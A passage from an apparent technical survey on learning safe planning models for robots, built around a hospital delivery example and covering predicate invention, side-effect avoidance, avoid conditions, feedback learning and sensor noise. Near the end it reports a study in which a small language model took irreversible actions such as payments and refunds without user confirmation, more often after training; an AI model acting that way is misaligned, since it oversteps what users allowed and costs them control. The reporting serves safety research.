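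SkillWrapper looks for a new predicate when it finds a successful run and a failed run of the same skill that its current vocabulary does not distinguish. Either the model predicted success for both, or both produced the same change in the symbols. GPT-5 uses the pair to propose a predicate that might separate them, and SkillWrapper keeps the predicate if it fits enough of the data collected so far. If a hospital robot had crossed a dry doorway and slipped in a wet one, "the floor is dry" would be an obvious predicate to propose.

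Yang and colleagues define three properties of a learned model:

- It is correct if it predicts exactly the states from which each skill succeeds and the states that count as success.
- It is sound if, for every plan it allows, each skill succeeds and leads to the predicted symbolic state. The definition leaves out plans in which the model predicts two different effects for the same step.
- It is complete if every workable sequence of skills has a matching plan in the model.

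The SkillWrapper paper proves that a correct model is sound and complete, but not that the system finds a correct model, which no finite amount of data could ensure. The paper does prove that once the system has resolved every conflicting pair, the model agrees with all the transitions the system has observed. A further theorem shows that the average error on such data shrinks to zero as the robot collects more. With K rounds of data and a set H of possible models, the probability that this error exceeds ε is at most |H|e^(−Kε). This theorem assumes a deterministic world, a finite set of possible models fixed in advance, and correct answers from GPT-5 about which predicates hold in which images.

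SAM learning takes the vocabulary as given and can guarantee every plan after a single trace, whereas SkillWrapper can extend the vocabulary, but its theorems do not guarantee that any particular plan is safe to run.

The experiments test soundness directly by giving the planner impossible tasks, for which it should return no plan. In a simulated kitchen, SkillWrapper rejected all ten such tasks, but with the simulator's built-in predicates the system rejected only 42%. A version that explored at random also rejected every impossible task, but it solved only 4% of the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, so its perfect score is no more useful than that of a model that forbids every action. On a real robot arm, SkillWrapper rejected two-thirds of the impossible tasks. A model written by a human expert rejected 47%, so human experts also leave out relevant facts.

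SkillWrapper's approach is hard to apply to safe learning because both of its triggers require a failed run, and the system deliberately seeks out a mixture of successes and failures. Conservative learners are designed to avoid failures, so they also avoid the evidence that would expose a missing fluent. Even when runs do fail, a learner can identify the missing fact only if its sensors capture it. If wet and dry tiles look the same to the camera, no test on its images can tell them apart.

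Other systems learn predicates from successful demonstrations. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, use a language model to predict which actions change a predicate, then train a classifier on the demonstrations and send its errors back to the language model. This method looks for facts that the robot's actions change, so the user has to supply the goal predicates and the static ones, which stay fixed throughout a task. A floor that is wet for the whole delivery behaves like a static fact, so a person still has to think of it. Wang and colleagues also warn that methods that rely purely on pre-trained models may propose incomplete sets of predicates for unfamiliar tasks.

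### Changes that the robot does not make

*ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that only the agent's actions change the world. Its system learns processes that continue by themselves, such as a jug filling under a running tap. Each process has conditions that start it, conditions that must hold until it finishes, an effect, a strength that governs how likely the effect is, and a probability distribution over the delay. While a process runs, the planner can have the robot wait or do something else. In the hospital, a drying floor or a door on a timer would be such processes.

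The robot starts with one or two demonstrations, along with some basic predicates and a model of its actions that its designers supply. It then makes plans, tries them and revises the model. In one example, the robot spills water while following its plan, then revises its model and finds a plan that works.

ExoPredicator can represent much that a STRIPS model cannot, but it gives up the strict rule that a fluent keeps its value unless an effect changes it, and safe learning depends on that rule. In ExoPredicator, a fluent that no effect changes only tends to keep its value, with a strength learned from data. A learner can then no longer infer that an observed change must be an effect of the action, because a background process or chance might have caused it. The model gives the probability that a plan will work, whereas a safe action model gives a guarantee. A process can also start only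 under conditions that the predicates express, so the model still cannot represent a nurse who opens a door on a whim.

In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a doctoral dissertation on robots that plan with learned models, Quartey (2026) treats how a robot can recognize that its vocabulary is inadequate as an open research question. He suggests that a robot should respond to a planning or execution failure by looking for the missing distinction, for example by inspecting the area around an object that it repeatedly fails to grasp. He also proposes testing robots on tasks from which the designers have deliberately left out something relevant. Such tests would show whether a robot detects the limits of its vocabulary, which ordinary benchmarks do not measure.

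### Planning around suspected gaps

A modeller may know roughly where a model is weak. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) lets the modeller mark some preconditions and effects as possible, each with a probability. In the paper's example, a robot's gripper may have a fault that prevents it from lifting heavy balls, so "the ball is light" becomes a possible precondition of picking one up. If the gripper has the fault, trying again will not help, as it might with an action that fails at random.

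With K possible items, there are 2ᴷ complete models that might be the real one. The robustness of a plan is the total probability of the models in which it reaches the goal. In one worked example with three possible items, the plan succeeds in six of the eight models. If all eight are equally likely, the plan's robustness is 0.75. If the modeller thinks one doubtful precondition is 90% likely to be real, robustness drops to 0.55. A planner can look for a plan whose robustness is above a chosen threshold, often by adding actions. If the hospital robot could mop, for instance, it might dry the ward floor first in case dryness matters.

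Aineto and Scala's version of safe learning is a limiting case of this scheme, because a plan that works in every model consistent with the recordings has a robustness of 1, whatever the probabilities of those models. Nguyen and colleagues also allow plans with lower robustness, which helps when recordings are scarce and a failure is tolerable.

However, the method has the same limit as the others when a fluent is missing. The possible preconditions and effects must come from the model's own set of propositions, and the scheme assumes that the real model is one of the 2ᴷ. Someone can mark "the floor is dry" as a possible precondition of move only if the vocabulary already includes that fact. If it does, and the recordings include the fact too, SAM learning needs no annotation, because it will keep dry(y) as a precondition until a recording shows a robot driving safely onto a wet floor.

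## Plans that succeed and still do harm

When the hospital robot skids on a wet floor, the staff find out because the medicine does not arrive. A plan can also do damage when every action works and the medicine reaches the ward, but then the staff see a normal delivery.

*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) defines a side effect as any change in the real world that a plan causes and its goal did not explicitly prescribe. Most side effects do not matter. If the goal is in(box, ward), the robot's arrival in the ward is a side effect, since the goal includes only the box. An earlier definition, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022), counted changes to the planner's state. The newer one refers to the real world because a learned model may fail to predict some changes.

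### Bacteria on the wheels and an open fire door

Suppose the hospital has a fourth room, an isolation room for a patient with an infectious disease, and a nurse has left the box of medicine there. The goal is still in(box, ward). The planner sends the robot into the isolation room to pick up the box, then on to the ward. Every action runs, and the robot puts the box down in the ward. But its wheels also carry bacteria onto the ward floor. The vocabulary has no fluent for bacteria, so the planner cannot take them into account.

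The wet floor determined whether an action worked, which violated an assumption of the soundness proof. The bacteria don't violate any of the proof's assumptions, because they never stop the robot or change what its actions do to the fluents in the vocabulary. A real action model therefore exists in that vocabulary, and the learned model can be safe with respect to it. The theorem's conclusion is true even if patients on the ward fall ill.

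Suppose the box is back in the pharmacy, and the hospital forbids the robot to open the leaf from the pharmacy to the ward, so that patients cannot get at the medicines. The planner takes the route through the corridor. The door between the corridor and the ward is a fire door, which should stay shut, but the robot has no action for shutting doors and leaves it open. The vocabulary can describe the open door, though it could not describe the bacteria. The learned model correctly predicts that the door will be left open, as it did for the pharmacy, but again the goal does not mention the door.

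The hospital can deal with the fire door by adding "not open(corridor, ward)" to the goal. The planner will then find no plan, and the staff will discover that their two rules about doors leave the robot no way to deliver. They cannot add a similar condition about bacteria, because the action model has no literal for bacteria.

### Safeguards that nobody intended

A conservative learner sometimes prevents harm by accident. Suppose the vocabulary includes a fluent isolated(x), which is true of isolation rooms. The operators who recorded the robot's traces kept it out of these rooms, so every recorded move began and ended in an ordinary room. The learner therefore keeps "not isolated(x)" and "not isolated(y)" as preconditions of move(x,y), and the planner never sends the robot into or out of an isolation room. Although these preconditions resemble a rule for infection control, the learner kept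 them only because no recording had ruled them out, just as it kept "not open(y,x)" after the first trace.

One night a patient in the isolation room urgently needs a drug, so a nurse steers the robot in with the box and out again, then wipes its wheels with disinfectant. The log gains two triplets for move. The triplet for going in starts from a state where isolated(y) is true, so the learner deletes the precondition "not isolated(y)". It also deletes "not isolated(x)" because of the triplet for coming out. The log doesn't record the wiping, because the vocabulary has no fluent for clean wheels.

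After a single visit to one isolation room, the planner may send the robot through any isolation room on any errand, and nobody will wipe the wheels. The change applies to every isolation room because the learned action is lifted, and no later trace can undo it.

The update is an improvement by the standard of the soundness theorem. An isolation room does not stop a robot from driving, so "not isolated" was never a real precondition, and the new model is closer to the real action model. The planner can now find more plans, including harmful ones that the old model happened to exclude.

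Without the isolated fluent, the lifted learner would allow the robot out of an isolation room after a few recorded moves between ordinary rooms. Stern and Juba's unlifted learner would take longer, because it allows a move from the isolation room to the ward only after somebody records that particular move.

A hospital that wants to keep the restriction should write it down separately from the learned model. For example, it could manually restore "not isolated(x)" to the preconditions of the move action after each round of learning. The model stays safe in the technical sense, because an extra precondition can only reduce the actions it allows.

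### Six ways to leave something out of a goal

People who build a planning model by hand usually write the goals at the same time. Klassen and colleagues argue that the two then fit together, because the modeller includes only the facts that matter to the task and the goal covers them. With a learned model, the person who sets the goal may never have looked at the model. Their position paper lists six situations that lead to incomplete goals:

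1. The model matches the world, but the person writing the goal does not realize that some side effect can happen. Someone who tells a robot where to drive may not think about the vase in its way.
2. The person understands the world and also how the model works, but is wrong about what the fluents refer to. If the model has a fluent for "small", how small does an object have to be?
3. The person does not know which fluents the model has. A nurse who has never seen the vocabulary may not know that a goal can mention fire doors.
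4. The vocabulary has no fluent for the side effect, as with the bacteria.
5. The model wrongly shows the side effect as impossible, and the person relies on that.
6. The person has no training in planning and expects the system to fill in the gaps with common sense, as a human colleague would.

A safe action model rules out the fifth situation for every fact in its vocabulary, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. When they fail, as with the spring closers that porters can switch off, a better goal does not help, because the planner's model will show the goal as met when the real plan violates it. The soundness theorem does not rule out the other five situations. The second is a particular risk for systems such as SkillWrapper, in which a language model proposes the predicates, so no human has decided what counts as "small".

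Klassen and colleagues expect the sixth situation to become more common as untrained people start to use planners and as software turns spoken or written requests into goals. "Take this to the ward" is a complete instruction for a porter because a porter already knows not to leave fire doors open.

They also see an advantage in learned models. A large learned vocabulary may include facts that the person setting the goal never considered, and a planner can still take those facts into account. Several of the remedies below use such facts.

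### Documented cases and a way to classify them

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) collects cases from news stories and technical reports. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. In South Korea, another mistook a sleeping woman's hair for dust and locked onto it. Some cars with automatic lane keeping swerved left and right several times to work out their position, which can frighten the driver on a hilly road.

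Self-driving cars in Boston stopped and waited for seagulls that would not get out of the road, because their designers had programmed them not to run into obstacles. The cars' objective wasn't bad, but they lacked the knowledge that a car can edge forward to startle the birds, which the developers later added.

None of these machines planned with a conservatively learned action model, so the cases are not evidence about how often such models lead to harm. They do show that the problem arises in simple products with simple tasks. The Florida vacuum cleaner is most like the hospital robot, since it spread dirt while doing what it was built to do.

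Saisubramanian and colleagues classify harmful side effects by seven properties. The table applies them to the two hospital examples.

| Property | Possible values | Bacteria from the isolation room | Open fire door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | mild to safety-critical | safety-critical if a patient catches the infection | safety-critical if a fire breaks out |
| Reversibility | reversible or irreversible | staff can clean the floor but cannot undo an infection | reversible, since anyone can shut the door |
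| Avoidability | avoidable or unavoidable | unavoidable while the box is in the isolation room | unavoidable while the hospital forbids the direct route |
| Frequency | common or rare | rare | every delivery by way of the corridor |
| Stochasticity | deterministic or probabilistic | probabilistic | deterministic |
| Observability | full, partial or none | none | full |
| Exclusivity | stops the task or does not | does not | does not |

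The soundness theorem rules out side effects that prevent the robot from finishing its task, because a plan with such a side effect would not be sound. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe these side effects as relatively easy to identify. Side effects that do not interfere with the task are typically hard to spot at design time, and a sound plan can have any number of them.

### Changing as few facts as possible

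A planner that doesn't know what people care about could try to change as little as possible beyond the goal. Klassen and colleagues count a plan's fluent side effects, which are the fluents whose value differs between the start and the end of the plan when the new value is not part of the goal. A plan is fluent-preserving if no other plan for the same goal has fewer of these side effects.

In the original three-room hospital, with every door shut and no rule about the pharmacy door, the direct delivery has four fluent side effects. The robot is in the ward, it is no longer in the pharmacy, the leaf from the pharmacy to the ward is open, and the box is no longer in the pharmacy. The definition counts the last change even though no delivery could avoid it. A longer plan has only three side effects. After dropping the box, the robot opens the other leaf of the same doorway and drives back to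 the pharmacy, so its position ends up unchanged. A fluent-preserving planner would choose this longer plan, which leaves both leaves open instead of one.

To find such plans, Klassen and colleagues rewrite the problem so that an ordinary cost-minimizing planner can solve it:

1. They add an action called "end", which can run only when the original goal holds. After it, none of the robot's normal actions can run.
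2. For each fluent outside the goal, they add a "tick" action and a "cross" action. The tick is free and can run only if the fluent has the same value as at the start. The cross costs 1 and can run only if the value has changed.
3. They require the planner to tick or cross every one of these fluents before it finishes.

An optimal plan for the new problem is then one that changes the fewest fluents. In the hospital, the planner would account for twelve fluents. The direct delivery would have a penalty of 4, and the plan with the return trip would have a penalty of 3.

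### Protecting what other people can do

An open pharmacy door is no worse than a robot parked in a different room if we only count changed fluents. Klassen and colleagues therefore propose two measures based on the other agents who share the environment. In their example, roommates take turns cooking in one kitchen, and whoever cooks tonight should leave it usable for the next person.

A plan has a goal side effect on another agent if that agent could have reached some goal from the starting state but cannot reach it after the plan. It has a policy side effect if a policy, meaning a rule that gives an action for each state, would have led the agent to the goal before the plan but no longer does. A person whose usual route is blocked suffers a policy side effect, and also a goal side effect if there is no other route.

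The planner needs a list of goals or policies to protect, with a weight for each, and it minimizes the total weight of the ones it spoils. If the weights are the probabilities that each goal will be wanted next, the best plan is the one least likely to hinder the next agent. Earlier methods for agents that learn preserve the agent's own future abilities. Klassen and colleagues object that a tall robot can put something on a high shelf without reducing its own abilities, even though shorter agents can no longer reach it.

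The planning problem can be rewritten in the same way for both measures. For policies, the tick carries no penalty if the policy still reaches its goal from the final state. For goals, the rewritten problem includes an action that copies the state at the end of the robot's plan. The planner then tries to reach each goal from that copy using the other agents' actions, and adds a penalty for each goal they cannot reach.

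The researchers tested this on their own wildlife domain and on adapted versions of standard planning benchmarks, including floortile, in which robots paint floor tiles, and storage, which involves moving crates. In the wildlife domain, a robot truck has to cross a grid to reach a factory, and it drips oil on every cell it touches. A beaver and a raccoon cannot enter oily cells, and the animals have three possible destinations between them. The truck can clean at most three cells.

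| Problem and type of plan | Changed fluents | Policies blocked | Goals blocked | Planning time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, standard | 17 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Wildlife, fluent-preserving | 13 | 3 | 3 | 20.2 |
| Wildlife, policy-preserving | not reported | 1 | not reported | 6.5 |
| Wildlife, goal-preserving | not reported | not reported | 1 | 38.0 |
| Floortile-a, standard | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
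| Floortile-a, fluent-preserving | 2 | 3 | 1 | 16.9 |
| Floortile-a, goal-preserving | not reported | not reported | 0 | 56.4 |
| Storage-c, standard | 14 | 3 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Storage-c, fluent-preserving | 10 | 3 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Storage-c, goal-preserving | not reported | not reported | 0 | 16.2 |

Minimizing the number of changed fluents does not reliably protect other agents. In the wildlife domain, the minimizing plan changed four fewer fluents than the standard plan but blocked the animals from just as many destinations. In floortile-a, the plan that changed the fewest fluents blocked another agent's goal that the standard plan had left achievable. Minimizing changes did help in storage-c.

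The standard plan blocked somebody's goal in five of the twelve test problems, and the goal-preserving plans avoided every such block except one in the wildlife domain. But five problems is a small sample, and three of them are the same storage problem with different numbers of irrelevant objects. The method also scales badly. With three times as many objects, fluent-preserving planning took 164 seconds instead of 7.

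Suppose the list to protect includes a porter whose goal is that all fire doors are shut. The robot's plan, which leaves a fire door open, has no goal side effect on the porter, because the porter can walk over and shut the door. It does have a policy side effect if the porter's usual round doesn't pass that door, because the round left every fire door shut before the delivery and now leaves one open. The policy measure therefore catches the open door, provided that somebody put the porter's round on the list.

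Suppose a learner builds safe models of the porters' and nurses' actions as well as the robot's. If the planner finds that a nurse can still reach a goal after the robot's plan, the soundness theorem guarantees that the nurse can. But conservative models also rule out many things that nurses can actually do. The goal measure leaves out any goal that looks unreachable from the start, and the planner does nothing to protect it.

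All three measures work only if the vocabulary can express the relevant facts. The wildlife domain has a fluent for oil on each cell and rules for how oil blocks animals. Without them, the planner would predict that the truck harms no one. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also note that the method considers only what other agents want to do immediately after the plan, and that a robot might protect the listed goals by making unlisted ones unachievable.

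### Ruling out states in advance

A hospital that already knows what it wants to prevent can state it as an avoid condition, a formula over the fluents that must be false in every state the plan passes through, including the first. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies these conditions. Two examples are "the leaf from the pharmacy to the ward is open" and "the robot is holding the box and is in the corridor". Unlike the tick-and-cross method, which compares only the start and the end, an avoid condition also covers temporary harm, such as a fire door that is open for part of the plan.

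These rules suit safe action models well because any rule the planner enforces also holds during real execution. They also remain when new traces are added, whereas an accidental safeguard disappears as soon as one trace contradicts it.

A modeller could in principle enforce the rule by adding the negation of the forbidden condition to the goal and to every action's preconditions. Steinmetz and colleagues found that this works badly in practice because planners have to expand the resulting formulas, which can become enormous. With 30 minutes per task, a planner using this approach solved 43 of 573 solvable tasks, compared with 271 when it discarded forbidden states during the search.

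Their own contribution is to detect earlier when a state is allowed but every route from it to the goal runs through a forbidden state. One of their methods looks for traps, which are sets of states that a plan cannot leave for the goal without breaking the rule. This barely helped on solvable tasks, where the best versions solved 279. It helped much more in proving that a task has no acceptable plan. The best version proved this for 139 of 290 such tasks, compared with 83 for simply discarding forbidden states.

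The ability to prove that rules conflict is valuable to a hospital. When the rules about the pharmacy door and the fire door make a delivery impossible, a planner that only searches may run out of time without an answer. Proof of the conflict gives the staff a reason to change a rule or send a porter to close the fire door.

An avoid condition can use only fluents in the vocabulary, but it does not always need a fluent for the harm itself. The hospital has no fluent for bacteria, yet it can forbid every state with the robot in the isolation room. This rule is crude because it also bans harmless visits after which someone cleans the wheels. A more precise rule would forbid the robot to enter the ward after visiting the isolation room, but the fluents for a single state do not record where the robot has been. Planning languages have constraints on whole sequences of states, which could express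 such a rule. To write either rule, somebody has to know that robots carry bacteria.

### Asking people, or learning from their complaints

Nobody can list every harm in advance, so some methods have the agent ask the user which changes are acceptable. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent first assumes it may not change any feature the user might want left alone. If a plan exists under that restriction, the agent uses it. Otherwise it asks the user about a few well-chosen features. The hospital planner could ask whether it may leave the fire door open, but it cannot ask about a fact that no fluent represents.

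Klassen and colleagues mention a method without this limit, in which a planner produces a varied set of plans and the user picks one. A nurse would reject a plan that stops in the isolation room because the nurse knows something the model cannot represent. However, this method requires a person's attention for every delivery.

Learning from feedback spreads that effort over many deliveries. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) keeps the agent's original model and adds a separate penalty for harmful side effects. The agent gathers feedback, trains a statistical model to predict the penalty in situations it has not met, and then plans again. The task takes priority, and a number called the slack limits how much worse the agent may perform it to avoid harm. The algorithm finds the smallest slack that avoids harm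 entirely by computing the best possible performance with and without the harmful actions and taking the difference.

They tested this in two simulations on a 15-by-15 grid. In one, an agent pushes a box to a target as fast as possible and may dirty a rug on the way. In the other, a car may splash through puddles, which is worse if pedestrians are nearby. They compared several kinds of feedback:

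- In the first kind, a person gives the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions. About 500 answers were enough for a large reduction in harm.
- Strict approval, in which the person rejects every harmful action, did about as well with the same number of answers. Lenient approval, in which the person rejects only severe harm, left the mild harm in place.
- With corrections, the person watches, stops the agent before a bad action and names a better one. This needed the least data, but it also needs constant supervision.
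- With demonstrations, the person performs the task and the agent treats any difference from its own plan as harmful. More demonstrations did not always help, because the agent learned nothing about situations that the person never entered.
- Trying out actions in a simulator also worked after a reasonable number of runs.

The agent's state in these tests had no entry for "the rug is dirty", but it did have one for the type of surface under the box, which was enough to predict the harm. When the researchers removed the surface type, the agent could no longer learn properly, because the same action in the same apparent situation sometimes earned a penalty and sometimes did not. The driving agent also did worse without entries for puddles and pedestrians. So the vocabulary must include the circumstances that lead to the harm, even if it omits the harmed fact itself. For the hospital, isolated(x)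 would be enough for the robot to learn that leaving an isolation room is bad.

Combining the method with a safe action model would not weaken the soundness guarantee, because penalties only affect which plan the planner prefers, and every plan it can choose is sound. Collecting the feedback is harder, because some of these methods require the robot to do the harmful thing first, or to come close enough for a person to stop it, while conservative learners exist for settings where even one failure is unacceptable. Saisubramanian and colleagues also limit their method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical. Because the task has priority, an agent with too little slack will cause the harm anyway, which is tolerable if the harm is a dirty rug but not if it is an infection.

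### Harm that depends on the whole journey

A penalty for each action also cannot represent harm that builds up. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that splashes pedestrians, which passengers may forgive once but not throughout the journey. The bacteria pose a similar problem if the hospital cares only about the ward. Driving from the corridor to the ward is harmless unless the robot visited the isolation room earlier, and the current state doesn't show whether it did.

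Their method learns a small machine that reads a journey step by step, moving between a few internal states, and then classifies the whole journey as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful. For the hospital, two internal states might be enough, one for "has not been in an isolation room" and one for "has". The planner then tracks the states of both the world and the machine, and limits how often each kind of harm may occur. Trained on 75 labelled journeys for the box-pushing task and 300 for the driving task, the machines classified roughly nine in ten new journeys correctly.

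The planner avoided all harm of this cumulative kind in both simulations when it was allowed enough extra cost. In the box-pushing task, it had to accept up to 20% extra cost, and it found no solution at 15%. The earlier feedback method barely reduced how often the harm occurred, and at least 94% of box-pushing runs were still harmful.

Part of this gap is unrelated to cumulative harm. Srivastava and colleagues found that the earlier method also failed on simple harms from single actions, even when they gave it a perfect description of what was harmful. That method divides the slack among all the states instead of letting the agent use it where needed. In their test, wrapping the box in a protective sheet required 5 units of slack, which was the total available, but each state's share was about 0.05, so the agent could never use the sheet. The favorable results in the 2022 experiments come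 from tasks where the agent could avoid harm through many small adjustments, such as a detour around the rug, and may not carry over to tasks that need a single precaution that uses much of the slack.

This approach does not need a fluent for bacteria either, but it does need designers to list basic features for each step and people who can label whole journeys as harmful. Labelling may be hard because an infection may take days to appear, and by then the staff may not connect it with a delivery.

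### Changing the building instead

The 2022 feedback paper also proposes a remedy that does not depend on the agent's vocabulary. A person who sees what the agent does can change the surroundings so that the same behavior does less harm, while the agent keeps its model and objective. For the box-pushing task, the options included removing the rug, covering it with a protective sheet or moving a vase into a corner.

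The algorithm alternates between the agent and a designer, who stands for the human user. The agent shows the designer a few sample runs, and the designer estimates the harm, picks the change with the best balance of benefits and drawbacks, and tries it. The agent then plans again, and if it can no longer do its task well enough, the designer undoes the change. In the box-pushing simulation, the designer found a change that prevented the harm after seeing at most five runs, even when no route across the floor was harmless. In a driving simulation with potholes, ten runs were enough when the designer could evaluate every option.

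A disinfecting mat at the door of the isolation room would keep the hospital robot from spreading bacteria. The learned model stays correct because no fluent describes the mat and the robot drives over it like any other floor. Saisubramanian and colleagues call such a change policy-preserving because it affects only features that the agent does not use to make decisions.

Fixing the fire door with a spring closer is riskier because, like a new lock, it would change the real action model, and the soundness guarantee would no longer hold. The robot might plan to return through the door after it has swung shut. So the hospital would have to discard its old traces and record new ones after fitting the closer.

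### Tools that declare what they can destroy

Recent work on language models that use software tools addresses the same problem by declaring the tools' effects. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office with a calendar, a mailbox, contacts and a task list. The designers label each tool as one that only computes, reads data, makes changes that can be corrected later, or does something irreversible. Each tool also comes with a list of the data it reads and writes. A checking program replays the language model's actions and fails the task if anything outside the goal has changed, or if the model did something irreversible without the user's confirmation.

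The check for unrequested changes, like a count of fluent side effects, can only detect changes to things the simulated state contains. The confirmation rule doesn't have this limit, because a person can flag an action for a harm that the state cannot represent. For example, Kovalenko and Redchych label sending an email as irreversible because people will have read it, although the mailbox itself only gains a message. A hospital could similarly require a nurse's confirmation whenever the robot leaves an isolation room.

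Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, changed unrelated data in 10% of the office tasks and took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation in 498 tasks. After training on correct examples, it solved 99% of such tasks, and the first trained version broke none of the safety rules.

The researchers then tested the model in an online shop whose tools had never appeared in training. The untrained model made 7 unconfirmed payments, cancellations or refunds in 547 tasks, while the trained versions made between 24 and 37. The untrained model usually asked before it spent money, and training on successful office work weakened this habit, much as one emergency trace removed "not isolated" from the robot's preconditions, though by a different mechanism. Writing each tool's label into its description, and renaming some of the tools during training, reduced the number from 24 to 19. Another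 version, trained to turn down requests that its tools could not serve, made 64.

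## Errors in reading the state

The learner builds its action model from recorded sensor readings, and the planner starts from a fresh reading of the building. The soundness proof assumes that all these readings are correct. An error in the recorded readings damages the model and every plan built on it. Even with a perfect model, an error in the fresh reading can damage a plan, though only the one made from that reading.

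### One wrong reading in the log

After two traces, the learned move(x,y) requires robot-at(x), not robot-at(y), and open(x,y). Its effects are robot-at(y) and not robot-at(x). Suppose an operator records a third trace that starts with the robot in the pharmacy and the door to the ward already open. The door sensor wrongly reports the door as shut. The robot drives through, and the next reading correctly shows the door as open.

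SAM learning treats this triplet like any other. The literal open(x,y) is missing from the state before the move, so the learner deletes it from the preconditions. It is present in the state after the move, so the learner adds it to the effects. In the learned model, a robot can therefore make the move when the door is shut, and the move opens the door.

The next delivery starts with every door shut. The correct plan has four steps, but the planner now finds one with three: pick(box, pharmacy), move(pharmacy, ward), drop(box, ward). When the robot executes this plan, it drives into the door.

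A consistency check on the log would not catch the mistake. After every recorded move, the leaf the robot had driven through was open, as the false effect predicts. Later traces cannot repair the model either, because the learner never restores a deleted precondition or removes an effect.

### Which misreadings cost soundness

A misreading replaces a true literal with its negation. The resulting damage depends on whether the misreading happens before or after the action, and on whether the action changes the misread fluent.

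| Misreading | Example | What the learner does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True read as false, before | The open leaf ahead reads as shut before move | Deletes a real precondition and adds a false effect | Soundness |
| False read as true, before | The opposite leaf is shut but reads as open before move | Adds the false effect that move shuts the opposite leaf | Soundness |
| False read as true, before an action that makes it true | A shut door reads as open before open-door | Misses the effect | Completeness at most |
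| True read as false, after | The open leaf behind the robot reads as shut after move | Adds the false effect that move shuts the leaf | Soundness |
| False read as true, after | The opposite leaf is shut but reads as open after move | Adds the false effect that move opens the opposite leaf | Soundness |
| True read as false, after an action that made it true | A door still reads as shut after open-door | Misses the effect | Soundness, until a later triplet shows the effect |

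Two of these cases involve a missed effect, but only one is safe. If a shut door reads as open before the only recorded use of open-door, the result is the harmless model from step 3 of the proof, which allows the action only on open doors. (If open-door really required a shut door, the misreading would delete that precondition and cost soundness.)

If the door is misread as shut after open-door, the learner misses the effect open(x,y). It has also deleted open(x,y) from the preconditions, because the door was shut beforehand. The proof relies on a missed effect staying in the preconditions, so it fails here, and the model wrongly predicts that the door stays shut.

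A planner has little reason to use an action that seems to do nothing, but the same error can leave out one effect of an action that has several. Suppose robot-at(pharmacy) still reads as true just after the robot's first recorded move to the ward. In the learned model, the robot is then in both rooms at once, and the planner may have it pick up a box in the pharmacy after it has left. This is the only harmful error in the table that more data repairs, because a later triplet can add the missing effect.

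Most state readings in a trace are used twice, as the state after one action and as the state before the next, so a single misreading can give the learner wrong data about two actions. If an open door is misread as shut between open-door and move, open-door appears to have failed and move appears to have opened the door.

### Why more recordings make it worse

Suppose a sensor misreads a true precondition as false with probability q each time, independently. The precondition survives N recorded uses of the action only if the sensor is right every time, which has probability (1 − q)^N. A fluent that the action leaves alone appears to change whenever exactly one of its two readings is wrong, which has probability 2q(1 − q) per use. With q = 1%, the chances are:

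| Recorded uses | Chance that a given real precondition is lost | Chance of at least one false effect on a given unchanged fluent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 18% |
| 100 | 63% | 86% |
| 500 | 99% | over 99.9% |

The hospital's four real actions have seven preconditions between them. If 1% of sensor readings are wrong and each action has 100 recorded uses, the chance that the learner keeps all seven is 0.99^700, or less than one in a thousand. For the learner to keep even one precondition through 500 uses with 95% probability, the sensor can make only about one error in 10,000 readings.

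When sensor readings are noisy, the amount of data a learner needs for completeness can make its model unsound. Juba and colleagues calculate that 324 traces are enough to reach a set level of completeness in a small logistics domain. If each trace included one use of the truck's drive action and the sensors had a 1% error rate, that action's only real precondition would have about a 4% chance of remaining in the learned model.

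### Counting instead of deleting

The learner is vulnerable to errors because it acts on a single reading. Juba and colleagues believe they could extend it to handle independent random noise if every fluent has the same error rate, or if the rates differ but are known. Noise can produce any combination of readings by chance, so the guarantee would be only that the learned model is safe with high probability.

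The learner can count how often each candidate literal is missing in the logged states before the action. If the literal is really false before a fraction r of the action's uses and the error rate is q, it will be missing from the log in a fraction q + r(1 − 2q) of them. For a real precondition, r is 0, so the fraction is q. The learner can then keep the literals that are missing at a rate of about q and delete those that are missing much more often.

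For example, with an error rate of q = 1% and 500 uses, the learner might delete a literal from the preconditions only if it is missing from more than 25 of the recorded states. A real precondition would be missing from about five, and the chance of more than 25 is less than one in a billion. A needless precondition that is false in fewer than 4% of uses would usually stay in the model, which reduces completeness. Under this rule, more recordings improve the model because the learner can set its threshold closer to q. To learn effects, the learner needs a similar count of how often each literal holds after the action.

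If all the fluents share one error rate q below one half, the learner does not need to be given q. In the long run no literal can be missing less often than q, so the lowest rate at which any literal is missing in the log is either q or an overestimate. An overestimate only makes the learner keep too many preconditions. Goldman and Sloane (1992), in *Can PAC Learning Algorithms Tolerate Random Attribute Noise?*, proved that monomials can be learned under these conditions. Monomials are conjunctions of literals, the same form as STRIPS preconditions. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the learner has a high probability of finding a rule that is right in nearly all cases.

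### When each sensor has its own unknown error rate

Goldman and Sloane also found that the result no longer holds when each fact has its own error rate. They describe this kind of noise as nearly as harmful as malicious noise, and no algorithm can tolerate more than a very small amount of it.

To see why, suppose that every doorway has a green lamp, and the vocabulary includes a fluent lit(x,y) for it. Consider two buildings:

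- In building A, the robot needs an open leaf. The lamp has no influence on the robot and happens to be lit during 95% of its moves. The camera reads the lamp perfectly, but the door sensor misreads an open leaf as shut 5% of the time.
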